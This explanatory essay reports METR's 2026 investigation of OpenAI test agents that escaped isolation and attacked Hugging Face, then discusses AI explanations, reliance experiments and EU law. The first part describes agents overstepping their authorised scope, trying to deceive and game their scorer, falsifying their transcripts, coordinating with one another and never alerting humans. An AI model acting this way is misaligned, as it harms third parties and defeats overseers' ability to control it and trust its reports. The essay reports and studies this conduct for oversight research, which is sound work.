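After a real incident, investigators start with the agents' transcripts, which contain their actions, the results they received and often their reasoning. A transcript may be far too long for a person to read. Docent, a tool from the research laboratory Transluce, uses language models to search collections of transcripts. Investigators can ask in plain language whether any agent cheated, for example, and Docent finds and groups the relevant passages. They can also edit a transcript at a chosen point and let the agent continue from there.

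In August 2026, METR published the findings of a much larger inquiry. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models escaped the isolation of an internal cybersecurity test in July and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents were trying to do.

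OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each exercise, an agent had to obtain a piece of text, the flag, by using a specific weakness in a program. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

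Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators first had to find out whether the records were complete. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the attack, it could trace only 3 to an agent in the collection. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the collection contained about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had visited the board and supplied almost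 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of 6 more. Allowing for gaps in the transcripts, METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The model went through every transcript 12 times, looking each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. More copies of the model then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection, and the human investigators read what these copies picked out.

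### What the agents wanted

To study motives, METR had the analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The analysis agents tagged every motive they found in each agent's reasoning.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
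| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent had between three and four motives, so these counts don't show which was most important. When the analysis agents chose one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. It also considers the two motives hard to separate, since an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

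The agents' situation is better evidence of their motive than the percentages are. They had already worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise, so they didn't need to steal it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Many were convinced that their exercise was impossible, in which case there was no proper solution to find. Before the attack, they had spent most of their effort on ways to deceive the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. A wish to understand the scorer explains all this much better than a wish to steal answers does. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, and the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they had.

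The agents probably did not simply misunderstand the rules. In the sample that METR examined for this question, agents often wrote that what they were doing was not intended. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. A few declined to take particular steps for ethical reasons, and at least one refused to take part. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did.

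It is harder to tell whether self-interest, helpfulness or both were behind the most common motive in the table. An agent that wants to understand the scorer may hope to pass its own exercise or to help the others pass theirs. Only 21 of the 100 agents had the tag for helping, but METR found others that gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something.

Replays could distinguish between some of these possibilities. An investigator could put the research model back in the same situation, but make it appear that Hugging Face held only past solutions, or only the scorer's code. If the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, far more should join the attack when only the code appeared to be there. To test for helpfulness, the investigator could tell an agent that it had already passed and see whether it kept working to help the others. But METR could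 not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and restricted access to it. Replays with GPT-5.6 Sol would have been less informative, since it accounted for only about 5% of the attackers.

Without replays, METR relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out real causes. The agents were unusually open about cheating in their reasoning. They seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it, although they believed it would read the rest of their transcripts. That makes the motives they wrote down more credible, but a motive that few agents mentioned could still have influenced many of them.

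### Unreliable readers and altered records

The analysis agents also made errors. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one of the attackers had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic test. The analysis agent that described the change did not make the deception clear. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated its seriousness, because other agents had approved the change.

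This bias affects the question of motive, since a sympathetic reader tends to accept the reasons an agent gives for its actions. METR also could not rule out deliberate deception, because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It saw no sign of deception but was not confident that it would have noticed. A different model could have reread a sample of the transcripts, and people could have labelled some by hand, which would at least have given an error rate for the motive tags.

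Agents had tried to falsify their own transcripts to deceive the scorer, and at least 96 transcripts contained actions or results that had not happened as recorded. METR's first search for deception missed all of this. The falsified entries it eventually found were all small and obvious tests, and it thinks more serious tampering would have left some intermediate cases behind. But successful tampering is hard to detect, so where possible an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent can't change, such as the logs of the company it attacked.

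OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the text indicates any removal important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

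One OpenAI researcher said that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases. That could explain why they treated messages from strangers as assignments, and why so many joined the attack within hours. To test this, investigators would need to train a similar model without that training and put it in the same situation, which only OpenAI can do.

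## What explanations do for the people who receive them

METR's investigators wanted to know what had caused the agents' behaviour. People turned down by an AI system usually want grounds to contest the decision, and people who work with the system want to know whether to rely on its answer. An explanation that helps one of these groups can mislead another.

Suppose a lender's model recommends rejecting an application. It explains that the applicant's monthly debt payments of $900 are 45% of her income, and that the lender's limit is 40%. In fact she paid off one of her loans last year and now pays $500 a month, or 25%. (The case is invented.)

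- The applicant sees the mistake at once and can contest the decision. The explanation helps her even if it leaves out something else that influenced the model.
- The loan officer has to accept or overrule the recommendation, and has the same outdated credit record as the model. The figures in the explanation match the record, so a wrong recommendation looks well founded.
- An investigator wants to know whether the model holds everyone to the 40% limit. The explanation doesn't show whether the model is stricter with applicants of some religions, a possibility that Arcuschin and colleagues' experiment raised.

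Other kinds of information help the loan officer and the investigator more than the applicant. If the model gave its recommendation a probability of only 60%, the loan officer might look at the file again, but the applicant would have nothing to contest. The investigator is looking for a gap in approval rates between religious groups, but the applicant couldn't learn from that gap that her credit record is out of date.

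### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Researchers can study the loan officer's problem by giving people tasks with known answers and counting how often they follow an AI system when it is wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three such experiments with university students in scientific and technical subjects and paid them 10 shekels for each correct answer.

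In the first study, 27 students solved puzzles that showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing. For each puzzle, they chose an answer, saw the AI system's answer and then saw an explanation, and they could change their own answer after each step. Some explanations were short texts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Others were heatmaps from a different system, which marked the parts of the picture that most affected its answer. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the system's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations therefore made the students slightly more confident but no more accurate, although a study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

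The second experiment compared five groups of 20 students, one of which had no AI support. Each student solved ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the system was right on six and wrong on four. When the system was wrong, students who saw a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time (13 of 80 cases). Students who instead saw the system's probability for each option did so 37.5% of the time (30 of 80).

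This result justifies a larger experiment but doesn't establish that probabilities work better. The differences between the four groups with AI support were not statistically significant (p = .055). If the type of support made no difference, gaps at least this large would still appear in 5.5% of such experiments, just above the usual limit of 5%. The groups shown explanations and probabilities also saw answers from different systems. Claude wrote the explanations, while a network built for these puzzles produced the probabilities, and its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

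Correcting mistakes is also only part of the task, because people lose accuracy when they reject right answers. As the system was right on six puzzles out of ten, a student's expected accuracy is:

accuracy = 0.6 × share of right answers followed + 0.4 × share of wrong answers corrected

The students with written explanations followed 84.2% of the system's right answers, and those with probabilities followed 75.8%. The two groups therefore differed much less in overall accuracy, at 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities, than in corrections. Students without AI support scored 24.6%, and a student who copied the system every time would have scored 60%, so nearly all the benefit came from seeing the system's answer.

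Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other students ten verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and again got six of the ten right.

| Support besides the system's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
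| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the model's explanations worked best. The students who received them were the only group to do better than the system alone, but they still missed more than half of the system's mistakes. The paper reports the same value for the test statistic for corrections and for accuracy, which may be a copying error, but separate comparisons between the groups support the accuracy result.

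The contrast may exist because a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem, while a reader has to translate it back into shapes to use it on a visual puzzle. Another possible reason is that ChatGPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, so its probabilities were a poor warning. The experiments differed in too many ways to separate these reasons. Being able to check each step of the argument against the question probably also helped the students. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest people use self-explanations this way. A loan officer can similarly check a debt figure against a second record if she has one, but she can't check a prediction that someone will fail to repay.

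Other research has found less benefit. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. People relied on the AI system more, but their reliance on its wrong predictions grew at least as much as on its right ones. People who read persuasive explanations were less likely to outperform the system than those who saw a neutral explanation or only the prediction. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which covered older kinds of explanation, such as lists of the features or rules behind a prediction. People given these explanations often made no better decisions than people given the prediction alone.

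*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that findings on explanations and reliance conflict. In some of the studies it cites, explanations and links to sources reduced overreliance on AI systems, although few people examined the evidence behind the links. Explanations that draw attention to a system's uncertainty may also help. A loan officer therefore shouldn't trust a recommendation more just because it comes with a fluent explanation. She has better reason to trust it if she has checked something in the explanation.

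### What European law requires

The applicant has legal rights that the loan officer does not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives her the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

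Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

The Court explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value of each factor in her case and a list of other people's scores for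 comparison. The Court of Justice set different requirements:

- The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data the company used.
- It must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.
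- For a credit profile, a national court may accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.
- If the company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that others make with the help of an AI system. Article 86 applies to most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters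 most when a loan officer makes the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed many of the act's obligations. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the amendments changed neither the text of Article 86 nor the general starting date. The right has therefore formally applied since August.

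The practical effect of Article 86 is less certain. It covers high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the other listed uses. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the article. But she may not know that she has anything to ask about, because the Omnibus also postponed a duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or supports a decision about them (Stanciu, 2025).

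The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package, but these amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### Whether a model's own explanation would be enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires an explanation to be concise and readable, which a language model's self-explanation can easily be. The Court also requires it to describe what was "actually applied", which is harder to ensure because any particular self-explanation may be wrong. A lender that forwards one without checking it can't know whether it has met its duty. In the Austrian case, the Court held that if the real profile differed from the one the customer had received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the real profile.

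The applicant must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used. But a model's explanation might omit religion even when religion changed the decision. Article 22 generally forbids companies to base automated decisions on special categories of data, which include religion. Exceptions require safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The explanation could therefore leave out the applicant's strongest ground for contesting the decision.

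The Court's suggestion about different data is more promising. The lender can ask the model what change would have led to an approval, then run the application many times with and without that change. Suppose the model rejects the applicant in 190 of 200 runs when her debt payments are $900 a month, and approves her in 190 of 200 when they are $500. The lender can then report a measured effect, whether the model's suggestion came from self-knowledge or a good guess. A national court might well accept this as an explanation, although the test wouldn't rule out that religion also affected the decision.

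To comply with Article 86, the lender has to supply part of the explanation itself. An application doesn't show whether the loan officer will weigh the model's recommendation carefully or approve it without reading it, so the model can't describe its own role in the procedure. If she makes the final decision, the main elements of that decision include her reasons, and the model can at most explain its recommendation. A false account of the decision could hardly be called a clear and meaningful explanation, even though Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied".

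### Tests in place of explanations

In January 2026, a partner at the law firm Trilegal argued in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, that regulators should demand evidence of how AI systems behave instead of explanations. The lawyer says that putting a model's computation into a sentence loses essential information, as a shadow on a wall does for a solid object. The lawyer also argues that research on the inside of models is too slow to keep up with new releases, so companies mostly have models explain themselves, and the models tend to produce what people want to hear. The article adds that when many agents work together, one agent's account can't explain the outcome.

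The alternative is to set limits that a system must never cross, monitor it continuously and let people intervene when it crosses one. A financial agent would not have to explain why it hedged a currency if it stayed within limits meant to prevent breaches of money-laundering law. The lawyer accepts that explanations have some role, but thinks they will always be insufficient for systems whose internal logic nobody fully knows.

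An applicant sees only her own decision, so even a truthful explanation can't show her that the lender approves people of another religion more often. Finding that out requires comparing many decisions, which is a good reason for regulators to rely on such comparisons to find patterns. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Omnibus gives companies a broader legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, which makes the comparison easier. Limits work less well for influences that nobody has thought to monitor.

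Good overall results also don't settle a dispute about a single decision. Suppose an audit of 10,000 applications finds that the lender decided 97% of them correctly and treated all religions alike. That still leaves 300 wrong decisions, and the woman with the outdated credit record can't tell from the audit that hers is one of them. The Court of Justice of the European Union justifies the right to an explanation in essentially this way, reasoning that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't make full use of their right to contest it. A lender covered by Article 22 therefore can't offer her an audit instead of an explanation.

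A lender can also test a single person's case by correcting the debt figure in an applicant's record, running her application again and telling her the result. This gives her something to contest that doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own decision. She can't run the test herself because the lender controls the model, its instructions and the records it receives. If she doubts the result, she can complain to the data protection authority, which has the power under the GDPR to obtain all the information it needs from the lender.
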